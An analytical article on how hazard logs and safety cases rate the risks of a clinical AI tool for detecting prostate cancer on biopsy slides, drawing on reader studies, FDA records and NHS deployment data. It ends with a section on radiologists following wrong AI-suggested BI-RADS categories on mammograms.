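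Jia and colleagues also compared the table with the hazard log that the company kept during development. The tissue map, which was new in the UK and European version of the tool, lowered the risk from a misplaced marker but introduced three new hazards (H4 to H6). One of them, a map that covers too much, now has a higher rating than the misplaced marker. It can happen when the tissue cores are too close together on the slide for the software to separate, and it makes the calculated tumour length wrong.

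### Three patients

The paper has three examples from the hospital, which show that four of the hazards occur in practice.

Patient A had cancer with a Gleason score of 3 + 4 in his third sample. The tool also flagged a slide from his fifth sample and graded it 3 + 3, but that slide contained only inflamed benign tissue (H2). The false positive did not change the diagnosis, because he had cancer elsewhere.

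In Patient B's sixth sample, the tool correctly flagged a slide with a Gleason score of 3 + 3. The marker was on benign tissue (H3), and the tumour, 0.6 mm across, was elsewhere on the slide. The tissue map did highlight the tumour, along with some benign areas (H5). His other samples contained cancer too.

The tool scored a slide from Patient C as 4 + 4. The pathologist saw mostly well-formed, separate glands, which are typical of pattern 3, and reported 3 + 4 (H7).

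Patient B is the only published example of a misplaced marker from the deployment. Even if the pathologist had overlooked his 0.6 mm tumour, the other samples would have led to a diagnosis of cancer, so the misplaced marker could not have led to the worst outcome.

### The bow tie for the misplaced marker

At the centre of a bow tie diagram is the top event, which the Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (2024), written for the NHS, defines as what occurs if control of the hazard is lost. Jia and colleagues drew one for the misplaced marker. Sorted by when they act, its parts are:

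| Part of the diagram | Content for H3 |
|---|---|
| Context | The tool produces its normal output |
| Cause | The model misidentifies the suspicious area |
| Controls before the top event | Testing and tuning of the model, analytical and clinical validation |
| Top event | The slide's label is right, but the marker is on benign tissue |
| Controls after the top event | Tissue map, training not to concentrate on one spot, the instruction that the pathologist makes the final decision, and the pathologist |
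| Consequence | The pathologist fails to detect the cancer on the slide, or finds it anyway |

Once the tool is in use, every remaining safeguard depends on the pathologist. Even the map helps only if the pathologist looks at it and trusts it over the marker.

The diagram also gives the consequence only for the slide, not for the patient. Overlooking the tumour can affect the patient in the same ways as a false negative slide, which the team rated significant because the worst possible outcome is a missed cancer.

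The team's evidence that a misplaced marker can mislead came from *Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023), a reader study of the tool without the map. Jia and colleagues describe a pathologist in that study who first called a slide cancerous, then saw the correct label with a marker on benign tissue, and changed the answer to benign. Raciti and colleagues, however, report that four pathologists each changed an answer from cancerous to benign on a different slide, and that the marker was in the wrong place on only one of those slides. They thought the changes were probably transcription errors. The pathologist may therefore have followed the marker or may simply have recorded the wrong answer.

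Pathologists at the hospital found the cancer when they had the map. Jia and colleagues concluded that the worst credible consequence of a misplaced marker is "successful detection", so its severity is negligible.

### Was a missed cancer credible?

Their judgement is fairly well supported. The slide's label is still correct when the marker is in the wrong place, so the pathologist is warned that there may be cancer somewhere on the slide. A false negative gives no such warning. The pathologist can also search the slide before looking at the tool's output, which is hidden behind the "AI button". Jia and colleagues add that pathologists rarely rely on the marker alone.

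However, when the marker is in the wrong place on a slide with cancer, the pathologist sees a marker on benign tissue, just as with a false positive. The sensible response to a false positive is to look at the marked spot, recognise it as benign and move on, which is presumably why the team lists the marker as a control against false positives. But if the slide does contain cancer, the same response leaves the tumour undetected. Pathologists will also get practice at dismissing flags, because the company designed the tool to favour sensitivity and accepted more false positives in return.

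The map could distinguish the two situations, as it did for Patient B, but it is not an independent check because the same detection model produces both the map and the marker. If the map covers only benign tissue, the marker is presumably on benign tissue too, since it is placed on the spot the model rates as most suspicious. The map would then fail as a control on the slides where the pathologist needs it.

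The evidence from the hospital is also thin. One harmless case is compatible with almost any rate of harm. Even if 95% of misplaced markers misled the pathologist, a single case would have a 5% chance of ending well. The staff must have seen more misplaced markers than Patient B's, but the paper doesn't give a count. According to Browning and colleagues, the three hospitals read at least about 8,500 slides with AI. If 3,000 of those were correctly flagged and the marker was wrong on 2% of the flagged slides, the pathologists would have seen 60 misplaced markers. Even if none of the 60 had led to a missed cancer, that would rule out only rates of harm above about 5%.

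The main problem, which a larger count would not solve, is that the hospital can recognise a misplaced marker only if someone knows that the slide contains cancer. In routine work, the person who knows is usually the pathologist who has just found the cancer. If the marker misleads the pathologist, the case is recorded under H2, like any other correct flag that a pathologist dismisses. Unless a second reader or a later biopsy reveals the tumour, the hospital can identify only the misplaced markers that did no harm. The deployment could therefore have shown almost no consequence other than "successful detection".

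Misplaced markers may lead to missed cancers only very rarely, but a missed cancer is still a credible consequence. There is a plausible path to it, a possible instance in an earlier study, and no data that could rule it out. The map is a good reason to lower the estimated probability of this consequence, but not to exclude it.

The negligible rating also does not carry over to the US. The version described in *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Paige Prostate*, FDA's record of the device's US authorisation, identifies suspicious slides and locates a single focus on each. A US hospital using that version would have to assess the hazard of a misplaced marker without the map, which is the main control for it.

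### Changing the severity

If its severity is significant, the misplaced marker has the same levels as a false negative slide, low and significant, and its rating rises from minor to moderate. The hospital would then have to mitigate the risk further or explain why the tool's benefits outweigh it. That explanation might not be hard to write, since the tool also helps pathologists find cancers, but it isn't required when the rating is minor.

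The rating depends only on whether the analysts consider permanent harm credible, because at low probability the matrix gives a minor rating to negligible, minor and moderate severities alike. The rating would have stayed the same if the team had decided that a misplaced marker sometimes causes a severe but temporary injury.

It also depends on the low probability, which is questionable. Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises FDA files, lists a test of how consistently the tool places its marker. The location was correct on 56 of 57 slides with one scanner and on 53 of 55 across three scanners. These error rates, 1.8% and 3.6%, would mean 18 to 36 misplaced markers per 1,000 correctly flagged slides. The test was small, and its confidence intervals range from 0.3% to about 12%. Still, 18 in 1,000 seems closer to "can happen but not frequently" than to "rare, remote". If both debatable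 choices were changed, to medium probability and significant severity, the misplaced marker would move from the lowest rating on the matrix to the highest, a major risk that the hospital must mitigate.

### Where the pathologist enters the ratings

According to Jia and colleagues, the ratings describe the risk with the existing controls in place but before clinicians intervene. This distinction is hard to apply consistently, because the existing controls include pathologists' training, the instruction that they make the final decision, and the extra stain they can order.

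The team followed the principle for the false negative slide, where the severity assumes that the pathologist also misses the cancer. For the misplaced marker, however, the severity assumes that the pathologist finds the cancer. The team based this on its experience at the hospital, where pathologists had looked at the slides, and added that the severity would have to change if they became less vigilant. So although "successful detection" could refer to the tool's own label, which is correct before anyone looks at the slide, the team's reasoning depends on the pathologist.

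The difference is clearest in how the team treated false positives. Patient A's false positive slide did no harm, and neither did Patient B's misplaced marker. The team still kept the severity of a false positive at "significant", because another patient might have no cancer elsewhere and a pathologist might agree with the tool. If the team had judged false positives by experience at the hospital, as it did the marker, the published example would have supported a severity of "negligible".

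A delayed output is also negligible because pathologists can go back to reporting without AI, though Jia and colleagues say the failure would be significant from a technical point of view. Relying on the pathologist is more reasonable here than with a misplaced marker. A missing result does not point to the wrong place, the software displays warnings and error messages, and the fallback is the way pathologists have always worked. A pathologist can recover from a misplaced marker only after noticing that it is wrong.

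The team gives two other arguments for its severity rating of a discrepant Gleason score. The grading module receives only slides that the detection module has flagged, and doctors base treatment on several pieces of information, including blood tests and the stage of the cancer. The first argument concerns when a grading error can occur but not how much harm it does. The second is better, but it is again a reason to think that harm is less likely rather than less severe. The team acknowledges that a wrong score could lead to over-treatment, under-treatment or long-term side effects. If it had rated this outcome as it rated the false negative slide, the severity would have been significant.

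The last two columns below show what the team's matrix gives, at the published probabilities, if the pathologist follows the tool every time.

| Hazard | Published severity | Published rating | Severity if the pathologist follows the tool | Resulting rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: cancer slide labelled benign | Significant | Moderate | Significant | Moderate |
| H3: marker on benign tissue | Negligible | Minor | Significant | Moderate |
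| H7: Gleason score differs | Moderate | Moderate | Significant | Major |
| H8: output delayed | Negligible | Minor | Negligible | Minor |

The largest change in consequence is for the Gleason score, which would need mitigation. Medium may also be too low a probability for it, judging by later data from the same project. Browning and colleagues compared the highest Grade Group that the tool and the unassisted pathologist gave each patient with cancer. The two grades differed in 66 of 183 cases at one hospital and 48 of 98 at another, which most people would call often. If the probability is high, the rating is major even at the published severity. However, the grades were more than one group apart in only 13 cases at each hospital. If only those cases count, medium is about right.

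Small differences can still matter to the patient. After seeing the tool's output and resolving the disagreement, pathologists changed three patients' grades by one Grade Group, and local boards of specialists thought these changes might have affected their care. For one patient, monitoring without immediate treatment was no longer an option.

These inconsistencies probably arose because the team defined probability as the chance of a wrong output. That scale doesn't account for how often pathologists catch the error, so for some hazards the team factored this into the severity instead. If the team had rated each consequence separately, with its own probability of harm, it could have listed two consequences of the misplaced marker, a common one of negligible severity and a rare one of significant severity. The pathologist's skill would then have lowered the probability of the second consequence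 without changing its severity.

The US regulator, FDA, also considers that a qualified pathologist's reading, together with the clinical information, can mitigate the tool's false results, according to *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database*, a news item from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. This is reasonable as long as the pathologist's own checks stay as strong as they were before the tool arrived. One such check is the extra stain, which the team lists as a control for false negatives and false positives. Browning and colleagues found that pathologists requested it less often when they had AI throughout the reading. The share of cases with a request fell from 39% to 24% at the first hospital, from 26% to 14% at the second and from 40% to 21% at the third. Most of the avoided stains may well have been unnecessary, but a hazard log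 that lists the stain as a fixed safeguard does not account for the tool's effect on how often pathologists order it.

### The argument for deployment

The team combined its results in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular place. It drew the argument as a tree of claims. The top claim is that sufficient controls are in place for the risks of deploying the tool in the hospital. Separate claims below it cover false negatives, false positives and delayed outputs, and a single claim covers everything under the guideword "incorrect", including the misplaced marker and an incorrect Gleason score. The lowest claims are that specific controls deal with specific causes.

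All five of the lowest claims are marked "to be developed", because the evidence was to come from the wider evaluation and the hospitals' safety teams. Jia and colleagues therefore published an outline of a safety argument, which they say is only a snapshot. The misplaced marker shares a branch with four other hazards, so a reader who looks only at the tree would not discover that the marker's rating depends on a contested choice of patient consequence.

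They acknowledge other limits too. They had too little operational data to calculate how often each hazard occurs, so their ratings are qualitative. They could not fully evaluate how clinicians and the tool work together, because the probabilities leave out the clinicians. They did not study whether pathologists rely on the tool too much or too little. Hospitals that work differently may need different ratings.

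They add that their conclusion about the misplaced marker is limited by the observation period. They sensibly say that the severity "would need to be updated" if pathologists gradually stop searching the rest of the tissue for cancer, or for a more aggressive cancer. They think this could happen because a tool that repeatedly confirms a pathologist's opinion may earn more trust than it deserves. Browning and colleagues share the concern and recommend that pathologists continue to examine all the tissue on every slide.

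The update depends on somebody noticing the change. Jia and colleagues propose automated checks for new slides that differ from the training data and for declining accuracy. They also want hospitals to collect data on each hazard and its consequences, log the tool's outputs and the pathologists' diagnoses, and compare the two in regular audits. When a pathologist disagrees with the tool, the hospital should record why. The results would go into the hazard log, clinician training and software updates, and national surveillance might follow. Jia and colleagues expect reliance on the tool to vary widely between individuals, and think researchers must study it in real clinical work rather than in simulations. They also point out that nobody has a good baseline for how pathologists decide without AI.

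The record of disagreements is the most useful of these proposals for the misplaced marker, provided that someone other than the first pathologist checks it. A pathologist who has looked only at the marked spot will correctly record that the tool flagged benign tissue, but that record won't show any cancer elsewhere on the slide. A second pathologist could examine a sample of these slides in full and count how many contain cancer. That would give the hospital a rate for the consequence that the team left out.

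The project came close to doing this. In the second-read phase of the study by Browning and colleagues, the protocol required an extra stain or another opinion whenever the tool's flag, if correct, would have changed a benign case to a suspicious or cancerous one. This requirement no longer applied in the next phase, when pathologists could consult the tool from the start. In that phase, the tool flagged something in 13 of the 127 cases with a benign final diagnosis. Most or all of these were probably ordinary false positives, but a cancer missed because of a misplaced marker would have looked the same in the data.

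## What studies of pathologists show about the prostate tool's errors

In a reader study, the researchers already know which slides contain cancer, so they can count such misses. The reversed diagnosis comes from a study by Raciti and colleagues, which used 610 slides, of which 420 were benign and 190 had cancer or suspicious tissue. Nearly half of the 190 were hard cases, mostly tumours of 0.5 mm or less, because the researchers wanted to include the kind of cancer that pathologists overlook.

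Each pathologist looked at one slide at a time and answered "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer for more information". Deferring meant they wanted another stain, more sections or a colleague's opinion. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same slide with the tool's label and marker and answered again. They could not change their first answer.

The paper's abstract gives the number of pathologists as 18, and a later review, *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, repeats that figure. According to the methods section, 16 completed the study, which matches the totals (16 × 610 = 9,760 pairs of readings). Only two of them specialised in this field. Paige, the tool's maker, paid for the study, and most of the authors worked there.

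### Before and after the AI result

On average, sensitivity rose from 88.7% to 96.6% with the tool, and specificity from 97.3% to 98.0%. Both figures include deferrals as correct answers, assuming that further tests would have settled the diagnosis. That is reasonable for a slide with cancer, but for a benign slide it leaves out the burden of the extra tests.

FDA analysed the same study differently, according to its authorisation record (reproduced in Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*). It kept only one slide per patient, which left 527, and counted a deferral (a request for more tests) as a positive answer. Sensitivity rose from 89.5% without the tool to 96.8% with it, much as before. Specificity was only 88.4% without the tool and 89.5% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. So an unaided pathologist would have diagnosed cancer or asked for more tests on nearly 12% of the benign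 slides.

The gains varied widely between pathologists. One general pathologist's sensitivity rose from 73.1% to 97.1%, while one of the two specialists gained 0.6 percentage points. A hospital whose biopsies already go to specialists should expect a smaller gain than the average.

The pathologists changed their answer in 797 of the 9,760 pairs:

| Change after seeing the AI result | Pairs of readings |
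|---|---|
| Wrong answer to right answer or deferral | 341 |
| Deferral to right answer | 288 |
| Right answer to deferral | 114 |
| Right answer or deferral to wrong answer | 54 |

Only 74 of the 341 improvements ended in the right diagnosis. In the other 267, the pathologist replaced a wrong answer with a deferral. Much of the tool's benefit therefore came from making pathologists doubt their wrong answers, which would help a patient only if the laboratory then did the extra tests.

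### When the tool was wrong

In 15 of the 54 changes for the worse, a pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of benign to cancer. In four, the diagnosis changed from cancer to benign. The remaining 35 started as deferrals.

Raciti and colleagues describe 85.2% of the 54, or 46, as "Paige driven". Their definition of that term requires the tool to have been right, which cannot apply to a change for the worse, so they presumably mean that the tool was wrong and the pathologist moved to its answer. The details fit this reading. The tool had been right in all four changes from cancer to benign and in three of the 15 changes from benign to cancer, which leaves 47 pairs, one more than needed. (A caption in the paper attributes only 0.08% of the losses to the tool. As a share of all 9,760 pairs, 0.08% is about eight, the number of bad changes for which the tool was *not* responsible, so the caption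 has probably swapped the two groups.)

The tool misclassified 27 slides, flagging 22 benign ones and leaving five cancerous or suspicious ones unflagged. Each was read by 16 pathologists, so 432 readings involved a wrong result from the tool. In 46 of them (11%), the pathologist changed a correct answer or a deferral to the tool's wrong answer. In others, the pathologist will have made the same mistake as the tool from the start. No one corrected such a mistake; all 341 improvements were on slides that the tool had classified correctly. This isn't surprising, since a pathologist has little reason to reconsider an answer that matches the tool's.

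The FDA record reports missed cancers as averages per pathologist, which can be multiplied by the number of pathologists to get the number of readings. On the 171 slides with cancer or suspicious tissue, pathologists missed it in 288 readings without the tool. After seeing the tool's result, they changed 213 of these readings to "cancer" or a deferral. They also made 12 new misses. Four were the changes from cancer to benign, and the other eight were changes from a deferral to benign.

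Under the interpretation of "Paige driven" above, at least seven of those eight followed a false negative by the tool. Pathologists made 80 readings of the five slides the tool left unflagged, so *c*, the share of the tool's misses that the clinician also misses, was at least 9% in this study. It must have been higher if any pathologist missed the abnormality without help. But four of the five slides were in the ambiguous category and the fifth had 0.2 mm of low-grade cancer, so the study provides little evidence about larger tumours.

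### How often the marker is misplaced

Raciti and colleagues do not say how many of the 185 correctly flagged slides had a misplaced marker. FDA's record gives that number for a separate set of 311 slides with cancer or suspicious tissue. Three pathologists outlined the cancer without seeing the tool's results, and a marker counted as correct if it fell within a set distance of an area that at least two of them had outlined. The tool left nine slides unflagged and flagged 302, of which eight (2.6%, 95% confidence interval about 1.3% to 5.1%) had the marker in the wrong place. Almost half the slides had tumours of 0.5 mm or less, so the rate in a clinic may be lower.

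The FDA counted those eight slides as false negatives, which lowered the tool's sensitivity from 97.1% to 94.5%. Jia and colleagues rated the same error as negligible in severity. The FDA was measuring accuracy rather than harm, but its choice makes sense for a version of the tool in which the marker is the only guide to the cancer.

If the same 2.6% applied to the reader study, about five of the 185 flagged slides had a misplaced marker, and pathologists read those slides about 80 times in total. One reversal in 80 readings would be a rate of just over 1%. If only the slide with the reversal had a misplaced marker, the rate would be one in 16, or about 6%. The reversal shows that a pathologist can drop a correct diagnosis after seeing a misplaced marker, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times pathologists saw one and kept their diagnosis.

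The marker may also have had nothing to do with the reversal. In the four changes from cancer to benign, the cancers took up between 2% and 80% of the tissue, and a pathologist is unlikely to change their mind and call a slide mostly covered in tumour benign. If all four changes were recording errors, as Raciti and colleagues suspected, and five of the 185 slides had a misplaced marker, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one of the errors fell on such a slide. Coincidence is therefore a realistic explanation, and the reversal is only weak evidence that a misplaced marker can lead to a missed cancer.

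### What FDA required

FDA identified two risks to health, false negatives and false positives, each with more than one consequence. A false diagnosis of cancer could lead to unnecessary treatment and psychological harm. A false benign diagnosis would probably delay treatment and, in some cases, increase illness and death. FDA gave no probabilities for these outcomes. The company had submitted a hazard analysis that rated the probability and severity of each hazard, and FDA judged it sufficient. The record describes the analysis but does not give the ratings.

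The controls require the maker to test how accurately the tool locates suspicious areas, check that results agree between scanners, and run a reader study with and without the software. They also require a label that describes situations in which the tool may fail and tells pathologists to use it only alongside their full standard examination. These requirements apply to the whole class of device. When it announced the decision, FDA explained that later tools of the same type can reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already authorised.

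The most useful control for the errors above is the workflow for the second read. Pathologists who have already found cancer when they switch on the tool don't need to do anything more. The record describes changes from "no cancer" to "cancer" or a deferral, and from a deferral to "cancer", but none in the other direction. A pathologist who made only these changes could not withdraw a cancer diagnosis because of a misplaced marker, or dismiss a doubt because the tool found nothing.

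When pathologists in the reader study dropped their doubts, they were usually right. According to the figures in Innolitics' copy of the record, they changed a deferral to "no cancer" in 145 readings of benign slides and eight readings of slides with cancer or suspicious tissue. About 5% of these changes were mistakes, in a set with far more tiny tumours than usual. A laboratory that forbids such changes avoids those mistakes but has to carry out the 145 unnecessary investigations. However, nothing in the described workflow prevents a pathologist from ignoring the rule.

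### What this kind of study leaves open

The pathologists made a diagnosis before seeing the tool's result, so the study measures how the tool changes an existing opinion. This design suits evaluating the tool as a second read. The study can't show whether pathologists search less carefully when the result is on the screen from the start, which is how the NHS hospitals came to use the tool.

The study also had no group that looked twice without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from the second look. Raciti and colleagues answer that every improvement was on a slide the tool had right. This is fairly good evidence that the tool helped, but the tool was right on about 96% of the slides, so most improvements would have matched it anyway. A harder problem is that the pathologists knew they would see the slides again. If that made them less careful the first time, the measured benefit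 is too large.

The company's earlier study of a prototype left four weeks between the unaided and aided readings. NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and devices, reports in its *Clinical and technical evidence* that sensitivity rose from 74% to 90% and that pathologists corrected their readings of 61 of the 87 slides they had misread. The four-week gap makes it harder to remember a slide, but it also means that some answers will differ simply because people are inconsistent. Raciti and colleagues considered the study too small to justify routine use, and it had no option to defer.

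Both studies assessed slides individually, but a patient usually has a dozen or more samples. FDA noted that the 7.3-point gain in sensitivity would probably be "substantially lower" per patient, because cancer often appears in several samples and pathologists order further tests when in doubt. These two factors also reduce the harm from a false negative on one slide.

The false positive rate rises when results are grouped by patient. *Independent real-world application of a clinical-grade automated prostate cancer detection system* covered 600 samples from 100 patients. The tool's sensitivity was 99% per sample and 100% per patient, but its specificity fell from 93% per sample to 78% per patient. One false flag is enough to make a patient's whole case suspicious, while a missed sample changes the diagnosis only if the tool finds nothing in the patient's other samples. An analyst who uses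 slide-level error rates in a patient-level hazard log will therefore tend to overstate missed cancers and understate false alarms.

Some newer studies don't examine how pathologists respond to a tool's output. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a different prostate tool missed none of 109 malignant slides, while the consensus of 11 pathologists working without AI missed two. This is encouraging, although it is still compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 3%. But no pathologist saw the tool's output, so the study doesn't show what happens after the tool makes an error.

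### From a changed report to a changed treatment

The NHS study by Browning and colleagues comes closer to measuring effects on patients, because it recorded changes to their reports. In its second-read phase, pathologists at two hospitals completed their reports on 386 patients, then saw the AI result and resolved any important disagreement before the report went out. They changed 21 reports (5.4%), revising the grade in 19 and changing the diagnosis from benign to something more serious in two.

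Local boards of specialists thought that five of the changes (1.3% of patients) could have affected care. Three were the changes of grade described earlier. In the fourth, a patient whose report would have been benign turned out to have a low-grade cancer, and his doctors began monitoring it. The fifth patient moved from benign to the ambiguous category, so his doctors would be more willing to repeat the biopsy if his blood tests worsened. Neither of these two patients has had treatment as a result. It is hard to say whether they are better off, because monitoring may catch a cancer that progresses or cause years of worry about one that never would have.

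In 10 of the 19 grade changes, the final grade was neither the pathologist's original grade nor the tool's. One patient went from Grade Group 3 to 2 although the tool had suggested 4. The disagreement had prompted a second look. A discrepant score from the tool can therefore improve the report even when the score is wrong, and a hazard log is unlikely to include this consequence.

These second looks add work. Pathologists ordered an extra stain or another opinion after seeing the AI result in 158 of the 386 cases, and in 142 of those they did so because the protocol required it. The report stayed the same in 137 cases.

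Unlike the reader study, this one doesn't show how many correct diagnoses became wrong, because no expert panel established the true diagnosis. The pathologist who gave the second opinion also knew both the first opinion and the tool's output. If the tool had misled both pathologists, the change in diagnosis would be counted as a benefit among the 21. Browning and colleagues didn't follow patients long enough to see whether cancers spread or caused deaths, and they didn't record technical failures systematically.

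Some of the language around the project is therefore too strong. University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) makes a narrower claim in its text than in its headline, namely that the hospitals could deploy the tool safely "in NHS IT systems". The study supports that narrower claim reasonably well. The project's registration, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022), stated that there were "no risks to patients", because they received full standard care and experts made all the decisions. This treats the pathologist as a perfect risk control. Jia and colleagues, working on the same deployment, rated four of their eight hazards as moderate risks.

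### What happens when pathologists order fewer stains

Immunohistochemistry, the extra stain, is expensive, so laboratories would like to use less of it. Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tool could reduce its use in *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*. Their trial, CONFIDENT P, covered 237 slides from 82 patients in the Netherlands. The ISRCTN register of clinical studies lists it as a non-randomised, single-centre trial. In the control group, the laboratory stained every slide. In the AI group, pathologists examined the ordinary slides with the tool and requested the stain only when they needed it.

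Use of the stain per detected cancer fell by 45% when counted by patient and by 59% when counted by slide. This saved a modest €1,700, or about 34 stains at €50 each. Pathologists felt confident or highly confident in 80% of their diagnoses with the tool and 56% without it. They spent no less time on each slide when they used the tool.

Flach and colleagues conclude that the laboratory maintained its safety standards, and the protocol largely explains why. In the AI group, pathologists still had to request the stain for every slide on which they saw no cancer, so they saved stains only on slides where they had already found it. If the tool missed a tumour and the pathologist overlooked it too, the slide still went for staining. CONFIDENT P therefore shows that a laboratory can stop using the stain to confirm obvious cancers, but it provides no evidence that omitting the stain on apparently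 benign slides is safe.

The NHS hospitals had no such rule once pathologists could consult the tool from the start. They had stained only some cases before the tool arrived, and fewer afterwards. Browning and colleagues think the tool made pathologists more certain, because doubt about the diagnosis is the usual reason for requesting a stain. This explanation is plausible, and pathologists in the reader study also became more certain when they dropped a deferral, mostly correctly, after seeing the AI result.

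An invented example shows how much the staining policy matters. The tool flags none of 100 slides with cancer. The pathologist recognises the cancer on 60, is unsure about 30 and sees nothing suspicious on 10. In this example, the stain always reveals the cancer.

| When the pathologist orders the stain | Slides stained | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| For every slide they don't call cancer | 40 | 0 |
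| For every slide they are unsure about | 30 | 10 |
| For half the slides they are unsure about, because the tool's result reassures them about the rest | 15 | 25 |

CONFIDENT P followed the policy in the top row. A hospital that orders stains on request starts in the middle row and could move towards the bottom row as its pathologists come to trust the tool. The hazard and its worst credible consequence are the same in all three rows, but that consequence is two and a half times as likely in the bottom row as in the middle one.

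Nobody knows how far the NHS hospitals have moved, if at all. The mix of diagnoses did not change significantly at any hospital, which is evidence against a large rise in missed cancers, but a handful of missed cancers among the 604 patients in that phase would have been too few to detect this way. A hospital could check for missed cancers by staining a random sample of the unstained slides that both the pathologist and the tool had classified as benign. If a sample of about 300 slides contained no cancer, a miss rate above 1% would be unlikely.

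## A wrong cancer category on a mammogram

With the prostate tool, the consequence of an error depended partly on which further tests the pathologist ordered. With a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, the radiologist's result largely determines what happens next. Many radiologists summarize each examination with a category from the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). An AI tool can suggest the wrong category.

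### Two boundaries that matter

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | More images, or comparison with old ones |
| 1 | Negative | Next routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Next routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Repeat examination after about six months |
| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Treatment |

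Doctors rely on the category to choose the next step, although it is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Across categories 1 to 5, the next step changes only between 2 and 3 and between 3 and 4. The table below shows what can happen if the radiologist follows a wrong suggestion.

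| Correct category | Suggested category | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | None |
| 2 | 3 | An early recall, with some worry |
| 3 | 4 | An unneeded biopsy, or an earlier diagnosis if the finding is cancer |
| 4 | 3 | A cancer diagnosis delayed by months, or a needless biopsy avoided |
| 4 | 2 | A cancer diagnosis delayed until the next screening or until symptoms appear |
| 5 | 4 | Usually none, because both lead to biopsy |

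Five of these six errors are off by a single category, yet their consequences range from none to a delayed cancer diagnosis, so the size of an error is a poor guide to its severity. The consequences also depend on the woman's true condition. Most category 4 findings are benign, so wrongly suggesting category 3 for one will more often spare a woman a biopsy than delay cancer treatment.

If a hazard log has a single entry for "wrong category", the worst-credible rule gives it the severity of a delayed cancer diagnosis, even though some of the errors it covers are harmless. Two entries would be more useful, one for suggestions that wrongly cross a boundary upwards and one for those that wrongly cross it downwards. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, used a similar grouping. Its researchers counted a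 category as correct if it fell in the right group (1–2, 3 or 4–5) and scored the recommended next step separately.

The boundaries also depend on the screening programme. *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives an example from a reader study in which any score of 3 or higher means recall. Under that rule, a wrong 3 brings the woman back for tests straight away, and a wrong 4 makes no difference to whether she is recalled.

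Errors may also be more common near the boundary. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study in which a tool that sorts mammograms by risk put 7,365 false positives in its intermediate category and 3,625 in its elevated category. The researchers warned that recalls would rise markedly if radiologists felt they had to recall every woman in the intermediate category.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

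The best-known measurement of how radiologists respond to a wrong category comes from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category. The researchers said the suggestions came from an AI system, but had chosen them themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

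| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. On the researchers' measure of bias, they scored 4.0 for such suggestions, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, choosing too high a category would lead to extra recalls and biopsies rather than missed cancers.

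An analyst can use the table to find the probability of a wrong category given a wrong suggestion, which was 80.2% for inexperienced radiologists, 75.2% for moderately experienced ones and 54.5% for very experienced ones. This isn't quite the probability of following wrong advice. Radiologists chose the wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestion was right, so they would presumably have got some of the 12 with wrong suggestions wrong anyway.

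The radiologists also did not read the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall in accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. Part of the fall may exist only because right suggestions raised accuracy above its usual level.

### Explanations and warnings

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much each effect contributes. In the experiment, 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, for a total of 2,760 decisions. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. Four of the eight were too high and four were too low.

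The radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, and when they didn't click, they were correct 61% of the time. If 61% is a fair baseline, right suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 33. That baseline is rough, because the radiologists chose when to view the suggestion, and their correct decisions without it were mainly on clearly normal or clearly abnormal breasts.

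The experiment mainly tested two remedies. In the first part, one group saw only the suggestion, another could also open a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a third had the heatmap and a chart of features, such as the shape and density of a lump, that supposedly explained the suggestion. In the second part, the researchers tried to influence the radiologists' attitudes beforehand by showing them a video on the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both, while some radiologists watched no video. Neither remedy made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors.

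Radiologists opened the chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so it had little chance to help, but they used the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they had one. Most participants also weren't specialists. More than half read fewer than 10 mammograms a week, and 71% had no experience with AI or older detection software. The warning video may also have failed because general distrust doesn't help much when most suggestions are right. When the radiologists disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time.

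In a newer experiment with a more encouraging result, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of a real model's recommendations by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, the radiologists followed 65 of 180 wrong recommendations (36.1%) when they saw the recommendation first, and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with heatmaps.

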